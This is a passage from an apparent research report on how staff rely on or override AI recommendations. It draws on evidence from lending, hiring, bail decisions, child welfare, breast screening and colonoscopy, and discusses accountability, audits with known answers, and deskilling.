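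The evaluators also had different tasks. Almog's specialist was choosing people for future work, and might take heavy reliance as a sign that a worker had little to add. De Véricourt and colleagues' managers were paying for decisions already made, and could often compare those decisions with the AI's recommendations. Neither experiment varied these features separately, so it is unclear which matters.

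Asking advisers to record their own view first creates a record of every time they change their answer to follow the AI. If the order of the answers matters, this could have an unwanted effect, because an adviser who expects her manager to read that record has a new reason to stick to her first answer.

### Accountability for results and for method

An employer can hold an adviser accountable for how her decisions turn out or for how she reached them. The difference matters because good decisions can turn out badly. If she approves 20 loans that each have a 5% chance of default, there is a 64% chance that at least one will default. A manager who looks only at results will ask her to explain that loan, and she can defend it more easily if the AI also approved it. A manager who looks at her method will ask what she checked, and can ask this about any of the 20 loans.

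Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) that people doing a simulated flight task were less prone to automation bias if they expected to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability were for results, so the experiment did not compare them with accountability for method. Accuracy was also easier to achieve than it is in lending, because participants could check the computer's advice against reliable gauges.

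Mosier and colleagues found a similar pattern among professional pilots. Those who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. However, these pilots may have been more careful in general, so their sense of accountability may not have been the cause.

Research outside automation gives a reason to prefer holding people accountable for their method. Lerner and Tetlock's review, *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), concludes that people think most self-critically when they know in advance that they must justify their method to someone whose views they don't know. When they do know that person's views, they tend to adopt them. This could explain the result of the managers' experiment, because once people realise that their manager prefers the AI's answer, making them more accountable to that manager gives them more reason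 to choose it.

The type of decision may also affect how people respond to information about an AI's accuracy. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla told some participants that their source of advice had a high but imperfect accuracy rate. This made people rely more on advice from a person, but it had less effect on their reliance on an algorithm, especially when the decision concerned a company's reporting rather than its operations. If a bank publishes its AI's error rate to encourage appropriate reliance, the figure may therefore affect some decisions less than others.

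Advisers who are held accountable for their method may just repeat the AI's reasons, as most of the analysts in Anthropic's trial did. A bank would learn more by asking an adviser for something the AI could not have supplied, such as what the owner told her about a large order.

### Time pressure and caseload

Shaw and Nave's 30-second limit lowered accuracy but did not clearly change how well people told right advice from wrong. However, a 30-second limit on a puzzle poorly reproduces the pressures of a long working day. Parasuraman and Manzey's review linked complacency to handling several tasks at once, which is closer to a busy adviser's working conditions.

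ESMT Berlin describes a model in which a machine's prediction can increase some types of error and make a decision take more time and effort. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, who present the model in *Human and Machine* (2024), find that the extra effort arises when people are already short of time or attention. For example, an adviser who would have approved a loan after a quick look may need to investigate if the AI rates it poorly.

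This creates a problem for a bank that raises its targets after buying an AI. Suppose an ordinary file now takes an adviser 20 minutes, but one file in eight raises a doubt and takes an hour. Her average is 25 minutes, so she can finish 18 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day. If the bank sets her target as if every file took 20 minutes, she has to finish 22, which she can do only by giving most of the doubtful files only 20 minutes. Her manager would see higher output and fewer overrides, and might conclude that the AI had improved.

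### A trial with HR and finance managers

What an employer calls an AI could affect how responsible people feel for checking its work. *AI Framing and Review Behavior* (Bedard, 2026) is the registration for a planned trial of this question by researchers from Boston University and the BCG Henderson Institute, Boston Consulting Group's think tank. It contains no results.

The participants are private-sector managers who regularly review documents such as job descriptions or budgets. Each reviews five drafts containing deliberate errors. A third of the managers are told that the drafts came from an AI tool, a third that they came from a human employee they supervise, and a third that they came from "ALEX-3, an AI employee" they supervise. The drafts are identical across the three groups, so any systematic difference in the number of errors found must come from the label.

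The researchers also planned to measure whether managers escalate or delegate the work, how confident they are in signing it off and how they think firms should govern such systems. They aimed to register 1,400 people and expected usable results from about 790. The study would be much larger than the experiments with bankers and analysts, and its participants would be doing a familiar part of their jobs. But it varies only the label, so it would not show what happens when a manager's bonus or reputation depends on the review.

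### What a firm should reward and record

These experiments support rewarding advisers for accurate decisions and not assessing them on how often they override the AI. In the earlier example of a hundred loan files, a bonus for agreeing with the AI would pay most to the adviser who always follows it and gets 80 files right. The adviser with perfect judgement gets 92 right but agrees with the AI in only 88, so she would earn less. A bonus for each AI mistake corrected would also fail, because an adviser could earn all of it by overriding the AI in all 34 disputed files, which would correct 12 mistakes but reverse 22 right answers.

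Even a fair measure of accuracy is a poor basis for one person's bonus if it covers only a few cases. Suppose an adviser overrides the AI 20 times in a year. If her overrides were no better than coin flips, she would have about a one in four chance of getting at least 12 right.

The bank could instead ask an experienced colleague to review a random sample of her files, including some where she followed the AI, so that overriding it would not trigger a review. The reviewer would judge her work without knowing the AI's rating or how the loan turned out.

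For each file, the bank should record the AI's recommendation, the adviser's decision, any evidence she had that the AI lacked, and eventually the outcome. The bank will not have outcomes for the firms it turned away.

The records could also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. To know how far advisers rely on the AI, the bank needs to see when they change their minds, but workers in Almog's experiment changed their minds less often when an evaluator could see it. The bank could give individual figures only to the people who evaluate the AI, and show team averages to the managers who decide on pay and promotion. The workers in the experiment did better when their reliance was hidden from the evaluator, but advisers who know their employer keeps the figures may not believe that their managers can't see them.

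None of these experiments compared accountability for method with accountability for results among professionals using a language model. None followed staff for a year in which the same manager set their bonuses and decided their promotions. The penalties for overriding the AI and for relying on it were measured in separate experiments with different tasks. A bank could test both penalties on its own advisers, using old loans with known outcomes and varying what their managers could see. One group's managers would see only accuracy, another's would also see overrides, and a third's would see how often advisers had switched to the AI's answer.

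## Records from systems in use

Many employers have years of records showing what an AI recommended and what their staff decided. The people in these records were doing their own jobs, with real consequences, for far longer than any experiment has lasted. But the employers kept the records for other purposes, and the obvious ways of analyzing them can give the wrong answer.

### Why override records mislead

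Suppose a bank looks up 50 loans that its advisers made against the AI's recommendation. Eight of the firms defaulted, or 16%, compared with 5% of the firms the AI had recommended. The higher rate doesn't show that the overrides were mistakes, because the AI had rejected these firms as risky and may have estimated their average chance of default at 30%. They did better than that, either because the advisers chose well among the rejected firms or because the AI overestimated the risk for all of them. If a bad loan costs the bank four times as much as refusing a sound one, as in an earlier example, lending is worthwhile whenever the chance of default is below 20%. With 16% defaulting, these overrides were worthwhile as a group.

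When an adviser overrides the AI by refusing a firm that it recommended for a loan, the bank never learns whether the firm would have repaid. This is the problem of selective outcomes, in which the bank sees results only for the option somebody chose. More records of the same kind don't solve it, because the adviser had some reason for each refusal, good or bad, so the missing results are not a random sample.

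### Recruiters who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, examined 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Recruiters saw the ratings but could still hire whomever they preferred. The main measure of a good hire was how long the person stayed, because the median worker left after 99 days and the first weeks were paid training. Once a location started using the test, its new staff stayed about 25% longer.

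The researchers counted one exception for every pair of applicants in which the recruiter hired the lower-rated applicant but not the higher-rated one. They divided this count by the largest number of exceptions possible with the same applicants and vacancies. Suppose ten green and ten yellow applicants compete for five jobs, and the recruiter hires four greens and one yellow. She has passed over six greens for that yellow, which makes six exceptions. The maximum is 50, which she would have reached by hiring five yellows, so her exception rate is 6/50, or 12%.

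The 445 recruiters had an average exception rate of 22%. An exception rate one standard deviation higher, or roughly ten percentage points, was associated with 6% shorter employment for the people they hired, even among recruiters at the same location with similar applicants.

Some recruiters might have made exceptions because their green applicants were unusually weak. Unlike Dell'Acqua in his experiment, these firms had results only for the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues partly filled this gap by looking at green applicants whom a recruiter passed over and then hired in a later month. If the recruiter had judged well, the yellow applicant she hired first should have stayed longer. Instead, the passed-over greens stayed about 4% longer, although this difference could be due to chance. The result for red applicants was clearer. Passed-over greens stayed about 14% longer than reds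 hired as exceptions, and passed-over yellows stayed about 12% longer.

The records don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases in which the green applicants turned the job down. This is less likely in hiring rounds with at least as many green applicants as vacancies, and the main result held when the researchers kept only those rounds. They also checked whether recruiters had chosen people who would leave sooner but work better. For the quarter of hires with data on output per hour, exceptions did not raise output by any sizeable amount.

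The recruiters who overruled the test most often therefore probably did so too often, though some of their exceptions may have been good. They were filling simple jobs and generally did not supervise the people they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes. A bank adviser who has met the owner of a firm may have more to add.

### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, dealt better with selective outcomes. They studied 37,855 bail cases decided by 62 judges in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. A simple points system scored each defendant's risk and recommended release or detention before trial. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that the defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again. They overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain.

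Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Without any assumption about that behavior, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

Researchers could narrow this range because of the court's rota. Among people arrested at the same time and place, chance effectively decided which judge heard the case. This is called quasi-random assignment because the result is much like drawing lots, although nobody drew any. Each judge saw a similar mix of defendants, so researchers could use lenient judges' records to infer what would have happened to people whom strict judges detained if they had been released.

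Angelova and colleagues took all defendants at or below a given risk score and plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those the judge had released. Some judges had released nearly all of these defendants. The researchers drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if everyone at or below that score had been released. Repeating this for different scores let them estimate the algorithm's results at any release rate.

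They then compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate. Comparing misconduct rates alone would have been unfair, because a judge who releases only the safest defendants will see little misconduct even if she is no better than the algorithm at judging risk.

| Defendants released | Share of all defendants | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (estimate) | 100% | 14.7% |
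| Those the algorithm recommended releasing (estimate) | just over 80% | 13.8% |
| Those the judges released | 83% | 15.9% |

Misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been if the algorithm had decided at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen at random. The second result is possible because, as the table shows, the defendants they released misbehaved slightly more often than defendants in general would have, so the judges must have detained many of the wrong people.

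The comparison with random choice is less certain than the comparison with the algorithm. The 14.7% estimate is little more than one standard error (one percentage point) below the judges' figure, and the share of judges who did worse than chance could plausibly be as low as about 40%. The finding that most judges did worse than the algorithm held when the researchers extended the line differently, counted only one type of misconduct, or weighted each offence by its cost to society.

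### The judges who beat the algorithm

The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, so a person with algorithmic advice can outperform the algorithm alone in real work. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases also tended to do well in the second, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise, so their success was not just luck.

Stronger and weaker judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Experience, gender, race, politics and legal training didn't predict a judge's performance. A background in law enforcement was the only characteristic that did, and judges with one were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the stronger group.

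The difference seems to have come from how judges used information that the algorithm lacked. Weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to warnings from the pretrial services officer. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. In a survey, the weaker judges said demographic factors such as race mattered far more to their decisions on monetary bail than the stronger judges did. The stronger judges placed more importance on mental health, substance abuse and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

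These descriptions are tentative because the stronger group included every judge with more than a one in ten chance of beating the algorithm, not just the best 10% of judges. Angelova and colleagues had about 610 cases per judge on average, which was generally too few to assess individual judges reliably. A bank that wanted to give its best advisers more freedom would have the same difficulty, with fewer cases and a longer wait for results.

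In the hiring and bail studies, recruiters who overruled the test more often made worse hires, but judges' override rates had no clear relationship with their skill. Both results are possible because an override rate counts good and bad overrides together. An employer can't assume that either pattern applies to its own staff.

Override rates can also change without any change in the quality of decisions. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. A court administrator who wanted judges to follow the algorithm would have seen compliance improve temporarily, but misconduct rates barely changed.

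### Child-welfare staff with faulty scores

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created something close to a natural experiment on whether staff notice wrong advice. Staff at the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, a tool gave most cases a risk score from 1 to 20 and labelled the highest-risk ones as mandatory investigations, which staff could decline only with a supervisor's approval. The county later discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs, often recording a zero where the family had a history.

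De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 cases in which staff could choose whether to investigate. Staff investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those that should not have had the label. They therefore overrode the label more often when it was wrong, even though a supervisor had to approve each override.

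Staff were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. What the investigations led to suggests that staff judged well. More than half of the investigated cases with understated scores resulted in services for the family, compared with 15% of the others in that range. For overstated scores, the researchers saw a clear response only in the highest-risk cases.

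The 57% figure doesn't show that staff accepted most of the tool's mistakes. Staff investigated about 45% of all cases, and a call can justify an investigation even if its score is below the mandatory level. The researchers also compared the displayed scores with the scores the tool should have calculated, which are themselves only predictions. They couldn't see whether a family received services unless someone had investigated, so the problem of selective outcomes remained.

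The staff had unusually good conditions for catching this fault. They heard the call, which the tool didn't use, and could look up the correct family history in the county's database. They may have reached a sound view of the family without noticing that the score was wrong. They had also learned to assess calls before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. If the staff had relied on the same faulty data as the tool, they would probably have missed many more of the tool's mistakes.

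The US government's risk tool for immigration detention stopped recommending release after 5 June 2017. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, even though such recommendations had become much more common. Supervisors partly offset this increase by overruling more of the officers' decisions to release people. A manager who looked only at the override rate would have seen little sign that the tool had changed.

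### Loan officers and soft information

In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used the records of a company that lends to small businesses. According to the study's slides, *The value of Man in AI and Man*, loan officers made all the company's lending decisions until 2020, and an AI made them from 2021 to mid-2023. The company then had the officers make the final decision again, with the AI's recommendation in front of them, partly because it wanted to reach more clients for whom soft information might matter. Soft information is what an officer learns about a business that doesn't appear in its data, such as the large order in the loan adviser example.

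Chen and colleagues found that loan officers added more profit beyond what the AI's recommendations would have earned when they collected and used more soft information. This fits the theory that people contribute most when they know things the AI doesn't. Officers added less when their interests conflicted with the lender's, which suggests that they can also use their freedom to override the AI to benefit themselves at the lender's expense.

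The study looked at loans approved in 2024, including some that officers approved after the AI recommended rejection. The company could see how those overrides turned out, but not what it lost when an officer refused a firm that would have repaid.

*Second Opinions* compares borrowers with identical credit profiles at LendingClub, an American online lender that randomly selected some of them for verification by a person. The reviewers charged higher interest rates on average, and their changes helped to predict who would default, even after accounting for the AI's prediction. A higher rate could itself cause some borrowers to default, but the paper attributes the result to reviewers spotting risks that the AI had missed. Random selection makes this stronger evidence than a record in which staff choose the cases they review, because staff would tend to pick cases that already worried them.

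None of these lending records comes from a language model that drafts advice for a client. Such records would be harder to analyse because an adviser might only remove one unsuitable product from a draft letter, yet that could matter more than rewriting every paragraph. To study this, a bank would have to keep the AI's draft, the final letter and any conversation in between, and then decide which changes were important.

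### Breast screening in Germany

Mammography screening offers some of the best evidence of gains from AI in routine use. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed about 462,000 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists normally read each woman's images. If either sees something suspicious, a panel discusses the case and decides whether to recall her for further tests. In the AI group, at least one of the two radiologists used software with AI support.

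The AI marked more than half of the examinations as normal before the radiologists opened them. It also had a "safety net" for examinations it rated highly suspicious. The radiologist read the images first, and an alert appeared only if she judged them clear. This is a form of cognitive forcing that adds little time, because radiologists have to read the images anyway and the alert interrupts them in fewer than 1% of examinations. For examinations between these extremes, the AI showed no prediction, so radiologists never saw the kind of middling prediction that did harm in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment.

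After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they had AI support, 17.6% more than the 5.7 they found without it (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled women at about the same rate in both groups.

Much of this result depends on the adjustment, because radiologists chose which examinations to read with the AI. Some used the AI software for examinations it had marked as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. This put more suspicious cases in the comparison group and made the AI look less useful than it was. The unadjusted rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this behaviour and had to change their analysis plan. Their affiliations include Vara, the company that makes the software.

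Other evidence makes a real gain more plausible. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that MASAI, a randomised Swedish trial, found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it. MASAI used AI differently, to decide which images needed only one radiologist.

In the German records on the safety net, radiologists saw 2,233 alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, although the second radiologist might have caught some. The radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts, an override rate of 52%. That rate doesn't show whether the rejections spared hundreds of women unnecessary tests or included missed cancers.

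A screening programme can eventually check its radiologists' decisions, unlike a bank, which cannot see how a loan it refused would have turned out. Cancers the radiologists missed may appear within two or three years, either between screening rounds or at the next one. Follow-up should also help to show how many of the additional diagnoses benefited the women. More than half of the increase in diagnoses came from very early cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, some of which would never have become dangerous.

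### Radiologists who questioned the AI

Even complete records of decisions and outcomes would not show how people reached those decisions. For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina observed radiologists using AI tools in three departments of a major American hospital. One department looked for lung cancer, one for breast cancer, and one assessed children's bone age. In all three, the AI's results often differed from the radiologists' first judgement and came without an explanation, which made the radiologists less certain.

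Only the lung-cancer radiologists regularly used the AI's results to improve their own judgement. They worked out how its findings related to their own and tried to resolve the differences, which took a lot of time when they were already overstretched. In the other two departments, radiologists either ignored the AI or accepted its results without much thought.

The study covered only one hospital, and observing how radiologists work can't establish whose diagnoses were more accurate. But a manager would have to watch radiologists work, or ask them to explain particular cases, to distinguish those who carefully examine each disagreement with the AI from those who ignore its advice or accept all of it.

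### What a manager can learn from an override rate

An override rate is most useful for deciding what to investigate. If one branch overrides the AI three times as often as another with similar clients, its manager should find out why. A sudden change in the rate is also worth investigating, because the AI, the applicants or the pressures on staff may have changed. If overrides are concentrated among new firms, the AI may be missing something about them.

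A steady override rate should not reassure the manager much, because an AI can become less reliable while people follow it as often as before. Khoei found that automated car loan decisions became substantially worse relative to human underwriters' decisions during the pandemic, especially for riskier borrowers. Loan staff who overrode such a system no more often than before may have been following too much bad advice. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a similar problem in a trial installation of Google's mammography AI at 12 sites, where the data differed enough from earlier data that the researchers had to reset the AI's threshold.

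To find out whether staff are overriding the right advice, a bank needs outcomes for both the advice they accepted and the advice they rejected, or cases where it already knows the answer.

### Audits with known answers

A bank could use closed loan files to test its advisers as well as to train them. It would mix the files into their ordinary work under new names, with a few wrong AI ratings among the right ones, and count how often advisers followed the wrong ratings and the right ones. If a language model drafts letters to clients, the bank could plant a wrong figure or an unsuitable recommendation in some drafts.

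The faulty scores in Allegheny County were an accidental audit of this kind. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that creating such errors deliberately in live child-welfare cases would be unethical. A wrong rating on a closed loan file, however, harms nobody as long as the bank keeps the adviser's decision from affecting a real client.

The results would describe teams better than individuals. Suppose advisers accept about half of the wrong ratings, and each receives one wrongly rated file a month. After a year, the margin of error would be about 28 percentage points for one adviser's acceptance rate and about nine points for a team of ten. A year of records would therefore be enough to show whether a team has a serious problem, but not to rank its members.

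Selective outcomes would also affect the audit, because the files with known outcomes leave out the kinds of firm the bank usually refuses. Experienced staff could agree on the right answer for some refused applications, although they might share the advisers' mistakes. The bank could also make small loans to randomly chosen firms that it would normally narrowly refuse, and see how many repay. It would lose money on some of these loans but learn outcomes that its archive can't provide.

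A closed file can't reproduce a meeting with the owner either. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that loan officers add the most in these meetings, so an audit on paper would tend to understate what advisers contribute. Including notes from the original meeting would help. Advisers who know that some of their files are tests may also check everything more carefully, and the audit would then overstate how well they usually perform.

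The bank could also learn more from its ordinary files by assigning them to advisers at random within each branch. Each adviser would then receive a similar mix of applications, as the bail judges did. After a few years, the bank could compare the default rates of groups of advisers who approved the same share of applications, to see whether those who overrode the AI more often chose better loans.

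## Whether independent judgement weakens with use

An adviser who has AI ratings may put less effort into a file. This effort crowd-out can appear within a single session, and she can reverse it on the next file by reading the accounts properly. Deskilling, a decline in unaided performance after a period of working with automated help, is harder to reverse. A deskilled adviser would do worse than she used to even if she tried just as hard. A bank can also lose variety of judgement if advisers who used to disagree start giving the same answers, even as each becomes more accurate.

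It is hard to tell lost skill from lost effort. If an adviser's unaided decisions get worse after a year with the AI, she may have forgotten how to read a balance sheet, or she may be making less effort because she is used to the AI reading it for her. Practice might help with the first problem but do little for the second.

### Colonoscopies on days without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. The AI marks possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Because the clinics were taking part in a trial, the AI was on some days and off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with those from AI-off days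 in the three months after.

The main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. It fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

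The clinics' patients and workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, including those with AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have been less likely to have adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, and for more than a third of all patients the reason for the examination was unknown. Busier doctors may also have looked less carefully. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

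The examinations with AI add to the doubt. Doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of them, which is also below the 28.4% found before AI was introduced, although this smaller difference could be due to chance. In a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials, AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. A similar gain among the Polish patients should have raised the rate well above 28.4%. Either the later patients had fewer adenomas, the AI helped less than expected, or doctors looked less carefully even when it was on.

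Budzyń and colleagues also argue that the same numbers show how a trial could overstate the benefit of AI. Comparing only the later examinations would suggest that the AI raised detection from 22.4% to 25.3%. If using the AI had itself lowered the unaided rate, some of that apparent benefit would not be real. The same could be true of other trials in which doctors alternate between working with AI and without it.

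The clinics with the highest detection rates at the start had the largest falls. This could be regression to the mean, where an unusually good period is followed by a more ordinary one, but that explains the differences between clinics better than it explains why the rate fell at all four.

The harm to patients is also uncertain. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed, and doctors found cancer in six patients before and eight after. MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* wrongly describes the study as showing that doctors "got worse at detecting cancer".

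### Skill or attention

Doctors with decades of experience are unlikely to forget in three months how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suggest the doctors became less motivated, focused and responsible when working without AI. They cite an experiment in which people reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support, and another in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy when the AI was on.

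In a reply published under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) describe what happened as "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, doctors practise that part less and may pay more attention to others, such as making sure they have seen the whole surface of the bowel. They consider this unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. The general point is reasonable, but the Polish data don't show that the doctors got better at anything else.

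Budzyń and colleagues replied that they meant their study to generate hypotheses and that researchers still have to establish whether the effect is real. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians.

### Colonoscopies after the AI was removed

A larger study has since found no lasting loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Mori was also an author of the Polish study. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

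| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps while using the AI. Their detection rate afterwards looked higher than at the start, but adjusting for differences between patients removed almost all of the increase. The experienced doctors did not benefit from the AI, and using it did not clearly harm their performance.

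The result doesn't rule out a modest loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two. The less experienced doctors were still learning, and an average of about a year and a half passed between their first and last phases, so ordinary practice could have hidden some harm from the AI. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

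The two studies could both be right. The Polish doctors worked without AI on some days and expected it back on others, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone, which would fit a lapse of attention better than a loss of skill. Even a temporary loss would matter to a bank, because when the system occasionally failed, its advisers would be like the Polish doctors, working without an AI they expected back.

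### Four weeks with a chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab asked 67 people to judge over four weeks whether news headlines with images were genuine. According to MIT News, participants were 21% more accurate when a chatbot helped them. By the fourth week, their unaided accuracy on new items was 15 percentage points lower than before the study. About a quarter felt they were improving, even as their performance declined.

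MIT News doesn't mention a comparison group that judged the news for four weeks without a chatbot. Without one, the decline might be partly due to boredom or to harder items in the last week. The researchers had only about 50 validated news items, so a few difficult ones could have noticeably affected the results.

How the chatbot helped also seemed to matter. People did better on their own later if it had asked them guiding questions, although this slowed them down at the time. Direct answers were more likely to make people dependent. A bank could set its system to ask a junior adviser how she interprets a fall in sales before showing its own assessment. This would take extra time on every file, so it suits training better than routine work.

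### An accounting firm that replaced its software

A longer case shows how skill loss can stay hidden. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, studied an accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees in Northern Europe. For seven years, a program had calculated how much value clients' buildings and equipment lost over time and filled in the figures for their tax reports. The rules are complicated, and accountants learn them mostly through practice. The firm then dropped the program to simplify its IT systems.

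Three experienced accountants said they now struggled to do the work by hand. One of them, who had been at the firm for 15 years, felt unsure how to do it. The firm's staff had to relearn the task by doing it, which was laborious. An accountant who checked the tax figures in a spreadsheet found this "painstaking" but said it made the whole process clearer.

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain the loss as a vicious circle. The program works well, so people stop following what it does, stop keeping up their own knowledge and check its results only roughly. They then understand less, which makes them more dependent on the program. The accountants and their managers may not notice, because the reports keep coming out on time. The harm appears only when the program is no longer available or makes a mistake that someone has to trace.

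The software followed fixed rules and was not a chatbot. The evidence is 25 interviews with 16 people, and nobody tested the accountants before, during or after the seven years. Some of their difficulty may have come from learning a new system and having more work to do. Still, this was professional office work over years, and the accountants had no days without the software to keep them in practice.

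Losing a skill can also be harmless. The firm would have had little reason to worry about its accountants forgetting how to calculate depreciation by hand if it had never needed that skill again. The skill mattered because the accountants were still responsible for work they no longer fully understood. An adviser is in the same position when she signs a recommendation based on an AI's rating.

### Learning from AI

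Using AI can also improve people's own skills. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied customer-support staff whose AI assistant suggested replies during chats. When outages forced staff to work without the assistant, those who had been using it still resolved problems faster than they had before it was introduced, and the improvement was greater after longer use. They seem to have learned from the suggestions, which were based largely on how the best staff handled similar problems.

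The outages make this good evidence of learning, since staff did not choose when the assistant would fail. But speed in customer support differs from judgement about a loan. A support worker can memorise a good answer to a common question and soon finds out whether it solved the customer's problem. An adviser may never find out whether the AI's reason for refusing a firm a loan was sound, so she could learn its mistakes along with its strengths.

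Some evidence from medicine is also encouraging. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI did better in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally, although the study compared only six doctors. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which detection without AI did not decline after a hospital introduced it. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, and the weaker ones showed no significant change. However, doctors might have improved over three years without any AI.

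These results may differ from the accounting firm's because the support staff read each suggestion and decided whether to send it, while the accountants entered the data and received a finished figure. An adviser who reads the AI's reasons and compares them with the accounts is better placed to learn than one who receives only a rating, as long as the reasons are right.

### Surveys of staff

Surveys can reach far more workers than these studies, but they measure what people believe about their own thinking. For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), researchers from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported thinking less critically about the task, while those with more confidence in themselves reported thinking more critically. The survey questioned people only once, so it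 can't show that using AI changed how anyone thinks. People may also trust the AI most on easy tasks, which need less thought.

In August 2026, *Workplace Trust in AI* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported that 97% of surveyed workers said they still put human judgement first. Observed behaviour gives reason to doubt such answers. Many of the analysts in Anthropic's trial considered the recommendation their own, although the agent had often given its view first. These analysts weren't in the survey, so this doesn't prove the 97% wrong. But the MIT participants who thought they were improving and the accountants who didn't notice what they had lost also misjudged themselves. An employer that wants to know whether its staff can still work without AI has to test them.

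### A model of lost learning

An adviser who investigates a firm also learns something about its trade, which she may pass on to colleagues. If the AI tells her enough about the firm, she may stop investigating, and her colleagues lose what she would have passed on. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) builds a model around this side effect of investigating.

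In the model, a good decision requires general knowledge, such as how construction firms fail, and knowledge of the particular case. A worker's expected payoff, leaving out a constant, is:

Payoff = a × G(X) + b × G(X) × G(Y) − cost of effort

X is the precision of the community's general knowledge, and Y is the precision of the professional's knowledge of the case. G turns each into the probability that her estimate is close enough to the truth. Her own effort and the AI's advice both increase Y. The model multiplies the benefit of knowing the case by G(X), on the assumption that knowledge of the case is useless without general knowledge.

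Better AI advice makes a professional's own effort less valuable, because she already knows, from the advice, much of what she would find. More general knowledge raises that value, because she can do more with what she finds. She ignores what her effort adds to general knowledge, since her contribution is tiny and the benefit goes to others.

General knowledge also goes out of date. If uncertainty is defined as 1 ÷ X, it changes from one generation of workers to the next as follows:

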